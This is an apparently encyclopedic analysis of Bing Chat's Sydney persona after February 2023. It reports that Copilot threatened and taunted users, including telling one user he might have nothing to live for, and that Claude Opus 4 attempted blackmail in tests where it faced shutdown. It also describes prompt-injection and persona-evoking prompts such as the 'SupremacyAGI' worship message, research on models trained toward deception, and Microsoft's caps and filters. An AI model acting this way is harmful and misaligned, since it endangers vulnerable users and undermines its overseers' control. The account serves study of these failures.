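Users could still get Bing Chat to write as Sydney after the restrictions of February 2023, but usually only if they set out to do so. In spring 2023, Cristiano Giardina revived the persona with text hidden on a web page he had made to raise awareness of the security weakness, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT could be a security nightmare waiting to happen*. The most serious recurrence came in February 2024, after Microsoft had renamed the product Copilot. That summer, Sydney appeared in another company's model.

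| Date | System | What it wrote | How it arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Bing Chat | Replies as Sydney | Deliberately evoked |
| February 2024 | Copilot | Demands for worship, with threats | Deliberately evoked |
| February 2024 | Copilot | Taunts to people who had asked it not to use emojis | Mostly evoked, but at least one user may have been sincere |
| February 2024 | Copilot | A suggestion that a user might have nothing to live for | Disputed |
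| August 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B base | A rant about Kevin Roose in Sydney's voice | Deliberately evoked |

### Copilot's threats in February 2024

Late that month, people on Reddit and X shared a message to send to Copilot. The message included two false claims, that Copilot's new name was SupremacyAGI and that the law required people to worship it. According to Windows Central's *Meet Microsoft Copilot's "evil twin," SupremacyAGI*, an X user named Garrison Lovely needed a few tries before it worked. Copilot told him that it was his superior and his master. When he asked what would happen if he refused to worship it, Copilot threatened to hunt him down with drones, robots and cyborgs. It also cited a "Supremacy Act of 2024".

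The user's message plainly evoked this behaviour. It supplied the name, the law and the relationship between the two characters, and Copilot continued the story. Some users announced that Sydney was back. Others found that if they resisted too openly, Copilot ended the conversation, as Bing Chat had done a year earlier. According to the Daily Dot, Microsoft told Futurism that the replies were "an exploit, not a feature", and that it had added precautions and was investigating.

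Another set of replies is harder to classify. A Reddit user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder asked Copilot to leave out emojis, saying they would cause "extreme pain". Copilot used one, apologized, and then used emojis three more times. It then wrote that it didn't care whether the user lived or died. Davalos and Bass (2024) asked the user for comment for their Bloomberg report, *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot*, but got no answer, so it is unknown whether the condition was real.

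Jacob Roach, a reporter, assumed that such screenshots were fake until he tried the request himself. In Digital Trends' *‘Take this as a threat’*, he described 20 or more attempts in Copilot's Creative style, which was informal and used a lot of emojis. Sometimes Copilot said it would avoid emojis and then used one at the end of its first paragraph. Each time, the reply then got worse. One reply told him to take it as a threat, and another repeated at length that Copilot was his enemy and tormentor. When Copilot used no emojis, it closed the conversation and asked him to start a new topic.

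Roach also varied the request. Copilot did well when he asked it to avoid commas. When he wrote that emojis caused him "great distress", without mentioning PTSD, it still used them but mostly apologized. Copilot directed him to PTSD support in only one of all these chats.

The slip probably mattered because it became part of the text that the model was continuing. If that text promises not to hurt someone and then immediately says the thing that hurts them, its writer could be clumsy or cruel, and Roach got replies of both kinds. Branwen had noticed a similar tendency in Sydney. In Roach's tests the deterioration happened within a single reply, so limiting the number of turns could not have prevented it.

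### Colin Fraser and Microsoft's explanation

In the case that drew the most attention, Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, asked Copilot whether he should "end it all". It said no and told him he had a lot to live for. In the same reply, it suggested that perhaps he had nothing to live for and was not a valuable person, and added a devil emoji. It also said that it could say anything it wanted and that he had no way of telling whether it was honest.

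After investigating examples from social media, Microsoft said that the behaviour was limited to a few prompts "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems" and that people using the service as intended would not experience it. Fraser disagreed, telling Bloomberg, "There wasn't anything particularly sneaky or tricky about the way that I did that."

Gizmodo reviewed the whole conversation, and its article, which Quartz also carried, partly supports both sides. At one point Fraser put more than two dozen unrelated questions into one message. He also implied that Copilot had already called itself the Joker, although he had never asked it about the character. This looks like an attempt to confuse it, but the conversation had gone wrong before then. Fraser began by asking Copilot not to use emojis because they gave him panic attacks, and it used them in all six of its replies. It told him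 that it was a human prankster who had been trolling him all along.

Microsoft's explanation fits the worship message well, Fraser's list of questions reasonably well, and the emoji request badly. Roach admitted that he and many of the Reddit users were using the emoji request to try to break Copilot, and he thought that people using the chatbot normally shouldn't run into such replies. But a person with a real phobia could have sent the same words, and Copilot couldn't have told the difference. Asking a chatbot to leave out emojis is also an odd way to bypass a safety system, since nobody was asking for forbidden content.

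None of the published cases from February 2024 is confirmed to have come from ordinary use. The closest is that of the Reddit user with PTSD, but nobody has established whether the user was sincere. In 2023, by contrast, Bing Chat told a user who only wanted to see *Avatar* to apologize. Roach also found Copilot much harder to provoke than the original Bing Chat.

Microsoft said it had strengthened its safety filters and was helping its system to "detect and block these types of prompts". A month later it announced *prompt shields*, meant to recognize and block deliberate attempts to manipulate a chatbot. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Creates Tools to Stop Users From Tricking Chatbots* (2024) linked them to the recent Copilot replies, although the shields were for customers building their own assistants in Microsoft's Azure AI Studio. Both measures screen text going into or out of a model, and Microsoft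 did not mention changing the model that had written the replies.

### Whether it was still the same model

Roach wrote that the underlying chatbot hadn't changed since 2023. He was judging by its style, which gave his claim some support. The replies were repetitive and ended in emojis, like Sydney's, and one Reddit user received a declaration of love in answer to the emoji request. Roach also noted that ChatGPT, despite its faults, did not take on this personality.

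Gizmodo, however, reported that Copilot was running on GPT-4 Turbo, a later OpenAI model. If so, Fraser was not talking to the February 2023 model, and the resemblance most likely came from something Microsoft had added, such as its instructions or its own fine-tuning. But Copilot users may not all have had the same model. Microsoft was selling its Copilot Pro subscription partly by promising priority access to GPT-4 Turbo at busy times, which suggests that other users sometimes got a different model.

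The old model may have stayed available until August 2024. On 6 August, an X user called Lina wrote that Microsoft had removed "the model" from the options in Copilot Pro, and connected the removal to Sydney. People have taken the post to mean that Microsoft retired Sydney's model that day.

This evidence is thin because it is one person's observation that a menu had changed, and Copilot users could not see which weights each option used. The belief that this option ran the February 2023 model is based on how its replies sounded. The removal is plausible, because Microsoft had announced in May that it was bringing the newer GPT-4o to Copilot, and in October it relaunched the consumer version as a product separate from Bing. Only Microsoft could confirm when it last ran Sydney's weights.

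### Sydney in the training data of later models

OpenAI had already trained the model that threatened von Hagen when the affair began, so the model could get information about Sydney only from its instructions and web searches. Developers who trained models after February 2023 drew training data from a web that contained many articles, transcripts and Reddit threads about the affair.

Four days before Lina's post, another X user, xlr8harder, had shared a demonstration that let people talk to Sydney "inside the Llama 3.1 405B base model". It produced a rant about Kevin Roose. Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B both as a base model and as an "instruct" version that it had fine-tuned to be an assistant. The base model had never run in Bing and had no connection to Microsoft's weights.

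*What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, a collection of comments on Branwen's website, gives several reasons why Sydney should appear there first:

- Meta had collected a great deal of web text, which would include much of the writing about Sydney.
- The model was very large, and large models memorize more from a few examples.
- Meta had finished training it recently.
- Nobody had fine-tuned it to behave as an assistant, so nothing was covering the persona up.

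Branwen had argued in 2023 that the search engine gave Sydney a kind of outside memory. The newer claim is stronger, because a model that has learned the character in training doesn't need to search for it. Branwen expected the next generation, Llama 4, to imitate Sydney even better because it would be trained on images as well as text, and many of the original conversations survive only as screenshots.

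The Llama demonstration doesn't show that an assistant built on a base model like this one will start threatening users who ask about something routine, such as cinema times. A base model trained on a lot of text about Sydney should be able to write as Sydney, just as it can write as Sherlock Holmes. Branwen conceded as much ("of course it knows who Sydney is").

Branwen predicted that the persona would be present in models that companies keep private, but hard to bring out in normal use. People who did bring it out would need so much prompting that others would say they had induced it themselves. The prediction may be right, but it is difficult to test because a model that never shows Sydney would also fit it. Branwen also listed Copilot and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus among the newer models that had reportedly written Sydney-like text, but said only that they were "possibly" influenced by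 the old chats.

In *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (The New York Times, 30 August 2024), Roose wrote that chatbots had come to treat him as a threat because of his reporting on Sydney, and described his attempts to repair his reputation with them. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told him that chatbots are "highly suggestible" and that web text a model memorizes is "memorialized" in it.

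Riedl's remark explains how a model could associate Roose's name with the end of Sydney. But a chatbot that searches the web could also find the old articles when someone types his name, as Bing Chat did with von Hagen, and outsiders can't easily tell which has happened. A few hostile answers about one well-known columnist don't show that models are hostile in general.

Researchers have since begun to study the persona more systematically. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) collected 4,536 short texts that 12 models wrote on six topics under three system prompts. One prompt was empty, one was Microsoft's original Bing prompt as leaked by users, and one contained only the words "You are Sydney".

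Microsoft's full prompt describes a character with rules and a secret, so a model might play that character without ever having heard of it. The short prompt, "You are Sydney", provides only a name, so it better tests whether a model already knows the character. If texts written under it differ from those written under the empty prompt in ways that recall the Bing chatbot, the models probably learned the character from their training data. The corpus can't show how often the persona appears without being prompted, because the researchers asked for Sydney by name.

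### Whether stories about bad AI make models worse

If models learn how an AI behaves partly from what people write about AI, the Sydney coverage could affect their behaviour in ways beyond imitating Sydney. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled experiment on whether models learn from writing about AI in this way. They trained small language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI.

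One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI using a list of blocked terms, which flagged about 9% of the documents. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations. The artificial documents included news stories, research papers and science fiction.

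The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. Some scenarios came from articles on AI safety, and the artificial documents covered similar situations. Others came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for those, so they were a better test of whether the models applied what they had learned to other situations.

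| Text about AI in the training data | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI clearly helped, so ordinary web text does seem to push models somewhat towards the bad choices. Adding more stories of misbehaviour had a much weaker effect, raising the rate by six points on questions that resembled the documents and not at all on the others. Picking at random would give 50%, so the 51% doesn't show that the model consistently prefers bad behaviour.

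The results changed again after Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models as assistants in the same way. The model trained on extra stories of bad AI now made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that later training may remove bad behavior more easily if a model has seen plenty of it early on. Some other ways of adding such text, however, caused a lasting increase in bad choices. The benefit of the good examples also lasted. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on those examples made bad choices 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

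This is only indirect evidence about Sydney. The questions were about power and deception, not about insulting users, and the models were tiny by current standards. News coverage of one chatbot must also make up far less than 1% of the web.

Anthropic has made a similar claim about a full-sized model. In safety tests in 2025, its Claude Opus 4 sometimes attempted blackmail when it faced being shut down. In one test it threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. In May 2026 the company attributed this behaviour mainly to training on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s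 blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026) also reported that Anthropic thought this was the cause.

The explanation is convenient for a developer because it traces the problem to other people's writing. But it is compatible with the experiment by Tice and colleagues, and Anthropic published it together with its attempts to correct the behaviour. The claim covers stories about evil AI in general. Sydney is one of a great many, and some are much older and more famous.

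The stories may not even have to be about AI. *Story Imprinting* (September 2026) reports that assistants absorb traits from human characters who resemble them. The researchers generated stories in which one person helps another with a task. In one story, a friend asks a man named Alex to comment on a draft. Alex is obliging, except that he starts talking about bees whenever his friend tells him not to do something. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on conversations in which a user requests a story and the assistant supplies this one.

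Nothing in such a story indicates that the model should behave like Alex. If the model picks up his habits anyway, filtering out science fiction about rebellious machines would not be enough to keep unwanted traits out of an assistant. That result would also make Sydney's behavior a little less mysterious, because fiction contains far more jealous lovers and touchy employees than murderous computers.

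### Long conversations with other chatbots

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. For example, it said, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicidal thoughts, but after many messages it may give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. Microsoft had also linked Bing Chat's behaviour to long conversations, but Sydney argued with users who were right, while the risk with ChatGPT was that it would become too agreeable with a vulnerable person.

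The experiments on persona drift support OpenAI's concern for emotional conversations, though not for long conversations in general.

### What limits Copilot has now

The last turn cap Microsoft is known to have announced was 30 turns, in June 2023. It is unclear what limit, if any, applies to a Copilot conversation in October 2026. Microsoft made its voice mode and its slower reasoning mode free with no usage limit in February 2025, but that concerns total use rather than the length of a single conversation.

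Microsoft no longer makes every Copilot conversation start from nothing. Since April 2025, Copilot has had an optional memory that keeps a user's preferences and routines from one conversation to the next. In October 2025 Microsoft set out to give Copilot "a personality and identity", including an animated character called Mico. In August 2026 it announced that it would merge the consumer version with its workplace assistant and remove Mico. In Copilot's terms of service, Microsoft describes the assistant as being for entertainment purposes and warns people not to rely on it for important advice.

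## Does limiting conversations count as correcting the failure?

Quality managers and computer security teams both have standard terms that distinguish fixing a fault from fixing its cause. ISO 9000, the International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary for quality management, defines *correction* as action "to eliminate a detected nonconformity", meaning a failure to meet a requirement. *Cause Analysis and Corrective Action*, a guide from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), defines *corrective action* as "action to eliminate the cause of a nonconformity and to prevent recurrence".

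ISO uses "correction" in a weaker sense than the one that matters for Sydney. When a caretaker lets a tenant out of a jammed lift, that is a correction in ISO's sense, even though the lift may jam again that afternoon. Replacing the bent rail that caused the jam is what ISO calls "corrective action", and only that counts as a correction in the stronger sense.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar distinction in computer security, between containment and eradication. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) describes containment as "preventing the expansion of an incident". Eradication comes afterwards and includes deleting malware and fixing every weakness the attackers exploited. The comparison with Bing is loose, because NIST wrote this for intrusions and nobody had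 broken into Bing.

| What happens to the lift | ISO 9000 | NIST | Nearest equivalent in Bing Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The caretaker frees a tenant | Correction | No close match | The output filter deletes a hostile reply |
| The caretaker keeps the lift below the sixth floor | Correction | Containment | The turn cap |
| The engineer replaces the rail | Corrective action | Eradication | A change that removes the cause of the hostility |

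Containment is useful because it "provides time for developing a tailored remediation strategy", according to NIST's 2012 *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, since replaced. Nelson and colleagues also suggest considering how long a containment measure should last, which might be a few hours, two weeks or permanently. Microsoft gave no end date for the cap, and in early March it made this workaround part of the product's design. It explained in its release notes that it had added a turn counter and coloured lights under each reply so that users could see when they would have to start again.

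### A worked example

Whether a cap on session length reduces hostility depends on how the risk changes during a conversation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user sends 50 messages in a day and every reply has a 0.1% chance of being hostile, however long the conversation has run. The chance of at least one hostile reply is then 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%, whether the user has one session of 50 turns or ten sessions of five.

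Now suppose that the risk grows with length, so that the chance of a hostile reply at turn *k* is 0.01% × *k*. The first turn has a risk of 0.01% and the fiftieth a risk of 0.5%. For a session of *n* turns, the chance of at least one hostile reply is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)(1 − 0.0002) … (1 − 0.0001*n*)

With *n* = 50, the risk is about 12%. A five-turn session has a risk of about 0.15%, and ten such sessions have a combined risk of about 1.5%.

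| Chance of at least one hostile reply in 50 turns | One session of 50 | One of 30 and one of 20 | Ten sessions of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk at every turn | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Risk rises with each turn | 12% | 6.5% | 1.5% |

The five-turn cap helps only in the second row of the table. Even there, the model is the same in every column. The cap keeps users from reaching the sixth turn but doesn't make that turn any less dangerous.

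The example leaves out how severe the hostile replies become. The quarrel over *Avatar* grew nastier message by message, so a cap could cut such an argument short even if the first insult was as likely as before. The example also leaves out the daily limit, which does reduce the risk in the first row. Someone who would have sent 100 messages in a day has a 9.5% chance of a hostile reply, and stopping at 50 lowers it to 4.9%. But that reduction comes from halving use, which would reduce the harm from almost any faulty product.

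Microsoft could have found out which row was closer to the truth. For each turn, it could have calculated what share of the conversations that reached that turn became hostile there. But people in an argument are more likely to keep typing than people who have found what they wanted, so later turns would contain more quarrels and look riskier even if conversation length had no effect.

Among the published cases from February 2023, a five-turn cap would have ended the conversations of Thompson, Curious_Evolver and Roose before the chatbot turned on anyone. It would not have helped in the cases of von Hagen, yaosio or Ars Technica, and O'Brien's conversation is somewhere in between.

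### Arguments for calling the cap a correction

The language model was only one part of the search assistant Microsoft released. If the assistant is judged as a whole, the failure was that it insulted people, and a change to any part that stops the insults corrects the failure. Engineers often compensate for a weak component by changing another part of the machine. For example, a laptop maker whose processor runs hot may add a fan instead of redesigning the processor, and nobody would call the laptop broken afterwards.

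A correction need not change the model's weights. If Sydney's defensiveness came from having secret rules, deleting the secrecy requirement from the system prompt would remove that cause without changing the weights. The cap, though, only restricted how long people could use the chat at a time. Microsoft also treated the short conversations as temporary. Four days after imposing the cap, it wrote in *The new Bing and Edge* that many testers wanted longer chats back so that they could search more effectively, and that it intended to restore them.

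Microsoft had found that the vast majority of people got their answers within five turns, and Parakhin later said that nobody reached 30. A defender of the cap could therefore call it an ordinary design choice for a search tool, which needs only a few turns. But if hardly anyone had long conversations, the cap protected very few people. Parakhin had also said that most conversations lasted one to three turns, and the cap did not reduce whatever risk those carried.

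Harm fell after Microsoft introduced the cap, which is a simpler argument for calling it a correction. Within a week, reporters were writing about a chatbot that refused to discuss its feelings. That is much better than one that tells people to leave their wives. But the drop in harm doesn't settle whether the cap corrected the failure or only contained it, because either would reduce harm. Microsoft had also tightened the system prompt, and apparently its filters, in the same few days, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the improvement came from the cap.

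Long conversations at most exposed a fault particular to Bing's system, because ChatGPT also allowed them without producing anything comparable. A lower limit would count as a correction if length were the whole explanation, and some press coverage came close to saying it was. Digital Trends (2023) attributed the "unhinged responses" to high turn limits at the launch.

### Arguments against

One argument against counting the cap as a correction is that it did not change the model's weights. Given the same input, the model was just as likely to write something hostile as it had been the day before. Short sessions had also gone wrong, and people could still get the chatbot to write as Sydney after the cap.

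I think it is too strict to require that a model be unable to produce threatening text, because probably every capable chatbot released since Bing Chat would fail that test. A fairer standard is what the model writes when the user wants something else, such as a film's showing times. The cap also does poorly by that standard, but only where the trouble starts within five turns.

ANSI notes that a nonconformity often has more than one cause and that an organization should deal with all of them. Even if Microsoft was leaving the other causes for later, the cap did not fully deal with confusion in long conversations. It made confusion less likely by keeping conversations short, but it did not make the model any better at telling two speakers apart. Microsoft tried to do that with a different change a week later.

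### Did Microsoft identify a cause?

Microsoft had blamed the failure on the model copying users' tone and getting confused in long sessions. Parakhin had traced the confusion to the model losing track of who had written what. On 24 February he announced that Microsoft had fully rolled out a new tagging system, according to gHacks' *Bing Chat AI's new tagging system improves interactions significantly* (2023). When asked what the system did, he wrote that it "allows the model to disambiguate between different parts of the context".

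The context is everything in the model's input, and clear tags make it easier for the model to continue only as the assistant. According to Parakhin, the input had already contained some tags, so the new system probably made them clearer or added them to more kinds of text. Tags work best when a model has learned in training what they mean, so Microsoft may also have retrained the model to use them, but Parakhin did not mention it.

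The tags were the most promising change in the case, because they targeted a cause that Microsoft had named and let the conversation continue. Parakhin called them a prerequisite for Prompt v96, which was a prerequisite for raising the turn limit. gHacks later attributed the gradual increases in the limit to background changes that included the tags.

There are reasons to doubt that the tags solved the problem. The only public evidence that they worked is Parakhin's promise that users would see "significant" improvements. ANSI says a company should review whether its corrective action was effective, and Microsoft published no such review. In its April document on responsible AI, Microsoft named only the turn limit as its remedy for conversational drift. It would probably have mentioned the tags too if they had solved the problem.

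Microsoft identified a plausible cause of some of the failures, but its diagnosis didn't cover the threat to von Hagen. The company also never publicly discussed whether the secret rules in Bing Chat's prompt had contributed.

### Did the failure stay away when the limit rose?

ERA's *Preventive action*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency, reproduces an ISO note that says preventive action stops a problem from occurring, while corrective action stops it from recurring. For Bing Chat, the obvious place to look for a recurrence is in the longer conversations that Microsoft later allowed again.

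The company raised the session limit from five turns on 17 February to 30 on 1 June 2023, over 104 days. This is a *natural experiment*, a change that wasn't made for research but still varies the condition being studied. If the limit alone had been preventing Sydney's hostility, the hostility should have returned as the limit rose. By 4 March users had eight turns, enough for Thompson's conversation to reach the revenge plan and for the *Avatar* quarrel to reach its first insults. Thirty turns would have been enough for every February case with a usable message count.

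Users didn't post another wave of hostile conversations like February's that spring, and apart from one accidental drop, Microsoft kept raising the limit. The company seems to have been watching for trouble. When the limit first went to 20, Michael Schechter, a Microsoft vice president, wrote that the company was testing it over the weekend "to see how things go", according to Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat is testing 200 daily turns and 20 in-session turns* (2023). Microsoft kept the higher limit after that test.

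I take this as the best public evidence that something besides the cap had improved, whether that was the tags, the prompt or the model itself. But the experiment was a poor one, and there are other ways to explain the quiet:

- Public attention had fallen. An insult that would have made headlines in February might have got a few replies on Reddit in May.
- Few people may have used the extra turns. If Parakhin was right that "nobody hits 30", then raising the limit to 30 hardly tested anything.
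- Other containment was still in place. The system prompt told the chatbot to leave when it disagreed with a user, so it may have been saying goodbye in just those conversations where it would once have demanded an apology.

The last of these is the strongest reason to doubt that the problem was corrected. If Bing Chat allows longer conversations but ends them whenever they start to go wrong, users are protected, but nobody learns whether the underlying fault has been fixed.

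Microsoft could easily have run a better experiment. It could have randomly assigned users to a limit of either five or 30 turns in the same week, with the same model and prompt, and compared how often the chatbot became hostile. It could also have used its automated agent, which already simulated conversations with Bing, to run 30-turn arguments with the goodbye rule switched off.

Such a test needs many conversations. By a statistical rule of thumb, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that fewer than one long conversation in a thousand goes wrong therefore takes about 3,000 long conversations with no failures. That would be hard for a newspaper to run, but feasible for a company with a million testers and an automated way to label the results. Microsoft may have run such a test before each increase,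 but it published no failure rates. The public evidence is therefore only a lack of complaints, which Parakhin also thought he had before the launch.

### Could users still bring Sydney out?

Users could still prompt the chatbot into similar behavior after Microsoft limited conversations, as Giardina's hidden text and Copilot's demands for worship showed. Those results are weak evidence against Microsoft, because the users had largely written the character themselves.

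The request to leave out emojis is more troubling because it contained no instruction to be cruel. Roach found Copilot harder to provoke than the original Bing Chat, which again suggests that something other than the cap had improved. But none of Microsoft's measures made the chatbot fully resistant to deliberate attempts to evoke the persona.

### Did the remedy carry over to later systems?

A fix for the cause of Sydney's hostility should have been useful for Copilot and perhaps for other companies' chatbots, because developers who know why a failure happened can use that knowledge in later systems.

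The cap officially carried over to Copilot, since Microsoft still listed it as the remedy for drift a year after the launch. But it mattered less and less in practice, and since 2025 Copilot has even been able to remember things between conversations.

Microsoft may no longer have needed the limit because later models had a steadier default character, which would mean that better training was the real remedy. Or users may simply have come to expect long conversations, whatever the risk. In either case, the cap did not make longer conversations acceptable. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which suggests that the wider problem had not gone away. Activation capping, which researchers tried in 2026, is closer to a remedy that could carry over, because it acts on the drift while the conversation continues.

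### A verdict on each measure

| Measure | What it changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Session limit | The length of the conversation in the model's input | Containment |
| Daily limit | How much people could use the chat | Containment by rationing |
| Output filter | Whether a finished reply stayed on the screen | A correction only in ISO's weaker sense |
| Ready-made refusals | Which subjects users could discuss | Containment |
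| Prompt rules about ending conversations | What the chatbot did in a disagreement | Containment |
| Tagging system | How clearly the input marked who wrote what | Probably a partial correction, with no published test |
| Prompts v96 and v98 | Tone, refusals and abandoned conversations | Unclear; v98 was mainly meant to reduce refusals and broken-off conversations |
| Differently fine-tuned and RLHF-trained models | The weights | Possibly a correction, but Microsoft has not said when or why it made them |
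| Filters and prompt shields of 2024 | Which messages and replies got through | Containment |

The session limit was a reasonable form of containment. It was quick and easy to reverse, and it spared some people a nasty conversation. In their NIST guidance, Nelson and colleagues go further and recommend removing the root causes of an incident before a restored system goes back into use. Microsoft instead kept Bing Chat running while it looked for the causes. That was defensible for a chatbot that could only write text, although it meant that a million testers were using the product during the repairs.

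The conclusion about the tagging system could change more easily than those about the other measures. To test it, Microsoft would need to compare long conversations from just before and just after the rollout, with everything else held constant. This might be hard even with full access to the logs, because Prompt v96 was running by the end of February. That leaves at most a few days when the tags were new and the old prompt was still in use.

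## What the case shows about finding failures by release

Microsoft's executives presented Sydney as an example of why companies should release AI systems early. Together, their statements form an argument with four premises: users found the failure within days, no laboratory could have found it, Microsoft fixed it quickly, and it did little harm. If all four are true, Microsoft learned something important while doing little harm.

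The second premise comes from two statements made on 15 February 2023. Microsoft wrote in a post that improving Bing "can't be done solely in the lab", and Scott told Roose that such things were "impossible to discover in the lab". According to Mollman (2023), in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing*, Scott was also glad the conversation was "happening out in the open".

OpenAI made the general case for finding failures by release. In a 16 February post about bias in ChatGPT, it shared some of its guidelines for the people who help fine-tune the model. It had revised them in December, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, after hearing from users, which is much how advocates of iterative deployment say the process works.

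A week after the cap, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which did not mention Bing but applied the same policy to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), the company's term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wanted to release weaker systems first, so that nobody would have only "one shot to get it right", and to learn through "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". People could then work out what they wanted from AI "while the stakes are relatively low".

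Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Lesley Stahl, "We were able to fix the problem in 24 hours," in CBS News' *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, which aired on 5 March. Stahl replied that she had tried Bing before and after, and that it was no longer fun. Smith compared the company to a driver who slows down, builds guardrails and then speeds up again.

### Whether a laboratory could have found it

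Scott's "impossible" is a much stronger claim than Microsoft's "solely", which allows for lab testing to find most failures and users to find the rest. A simple calculation with invented numbers supports the weaker claim. If one ordinary conversation in a thousand turns hostile, testers who hold 500 ordinary conversations have about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of seeing no hostility. A preview with hundreds of thousands of users is practically certain to produce some hostile conversations.

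But testers don't have to hold ordinary conversations. If one argument in twenty turns hostile, a tester who starts a hundred arguments has less than a 1% chance of missing the problem. Testers only have to think of arguing with the chatbot or talking to it for two hours. Mehdi, the Microsoft vice president, admitted in the NPR report carried by WHYY that the company had not expected hours-long conversations that veered into personal territory. So nobody had thought of the test, but it might have found the problem if someone had.

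Later work also makes it hard to defend the claim that Sydney was "impossible" to find before release. By April 2023, Microsoft was using an automated agent to test Bing with simulated conversations, and Lu and colleagues later used simulated users to produce persona drift in other models. Neither example proves that an engineer would have found Sydney in January 2023, since it is much easier to look for a known failure.

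Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist, accepted that a company may lose to its competitors if it tries to anticipate every interaction, and he thought it "very unclear" where to draw the line. He still considered the release irresponsible for a product that would interact with so many people. His objection does not rule out a release to a few thousand people, and Microsoft had already run a small release in India.

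### Ten days or 86

The November complaint shows that finding the failure did not require a worldwide launch. It does not refute Scott, because it came from a user, and the Indian test was a release rather than a laboratory test. It also changes the estimate of how long Microsoft took to correct the failure, or at least to do anything visible about it.

| Starting point | Date | Days until the cap of 17 February 2023 |
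|---|---|---|
| First known complaint of hostility, from India | 23 November 2022 | 86 |
| Launch | 7 February 2023 | 10 |
| The quarrel over *Avatar* | 12 February 2023 | 5 |
| Roose's column | 16 February 2023 | 1 |

Of the 86 days Microsoft had, 76 came before the launch. Smith's figure of 24 hours matches only the last row, so he was probably counting from Roose's column. The last row may also slightly overstate the column's influence, because Scott had told Roose a day before it appeared that Microsoft might experiment with limiting conversation lengths. But Scott was speaking to a columnist who was about to publish the transcript, so the coming column may already have influenced him.

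The ten-day count measures how fast Microsoft reacted to a scandal. The 86-day count is the better measure for the claim that release leads to correction, because detection starts when someone reports a failure, not when a newspaper covers it.

Marcus, in *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, made this point with a timeline. It runs from Tay in 2016 through Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of June 2022 to an essay by Smith, published days before the launch, on building AI "responsibly and ethically". Marcus put the November complaint last. He asked whether Microsoft, "The Responsible AI Company", had known how its chatbot could behave and "powered through", forcing Google to abandon its caution. He left the conclusion to "readers, Congress and investors".

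The word "known" overstates the evidence. The complaint was on Microsoft's website, but the only employee known to have read it didn't understand it. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* does the same, but its reporter found more of the chatbot's replies further down the thread, posted by a second user who had access from the second week of December to the first week of January. In one, after a string of similar comparisons, the chatbot told the user, "You are human, and I am bot." Gupta's experience was therefore not isolated, and the chatbot was insulting people within about two months of the launch.

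On this evidence, users had found the failure before the launch, and Microsoft had not visibly acted on it. The main reason to doubt Microsoft's inaction is Bloomberg's unsourced report that the company spent months tuning its models against aggressive replies. If that report is right, the failure persisted in February despite months of work, and Smith's 24-hour fix seems even less likely to have corrected the cause.

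### If the November replies came from an older model

A Microsoft spokesperson told Futurism that the Indian Sydney ran on "earlier models" and that the company was working on "more advanced models to incorporate the learnings and feedback". Defenders of the launch can therefore argue that, if Microsoft had already replaced the model that insulted Gupta, the ten-day count is the fair one.

That would help Microsoft against the charge of negligence, but it would weaken the case for iterative deployment. OpenAI releases less powerful versions first so that developers can apply the lessons to stronger ones. An older Sydney in India would have been such a version. Its users reported the problem, and the next model did the same thing in front of a far larger audience. Anyone at Microsoft could have checked for the problem with very little effort by pasting Gupta's messages into the new model and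 reading the replies.

If the replies came from an early GPT-4 instead, Microsoft had 76 days' notice. On either assumption, releasing the chatbot exposed the problem, but the policy failed because nobody reported it to the people who decided on the next release.

Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, argued in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) that the companies were not really following the policy of gradual release. He described that policy as releasing one system, waiting until society has adapted and researchers have learned everything they can from it, and only then releasing the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November and helped Microsoft launch Bing Chat in February, and he expected GPT-4 within months. The researchers he had talked to said the existing systems already gave them all the work they could handle.

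Alexander also gave the best reply he could think of, which was that safety researchers learn more from advanced models than from primitive ones, so a developer might hurry through the early stages to leave more time for the later, more dangerous ones. He doubted this argument because it relies on companies slowing down when the commercial stakes are higher.

### Whether anyone learned the cause

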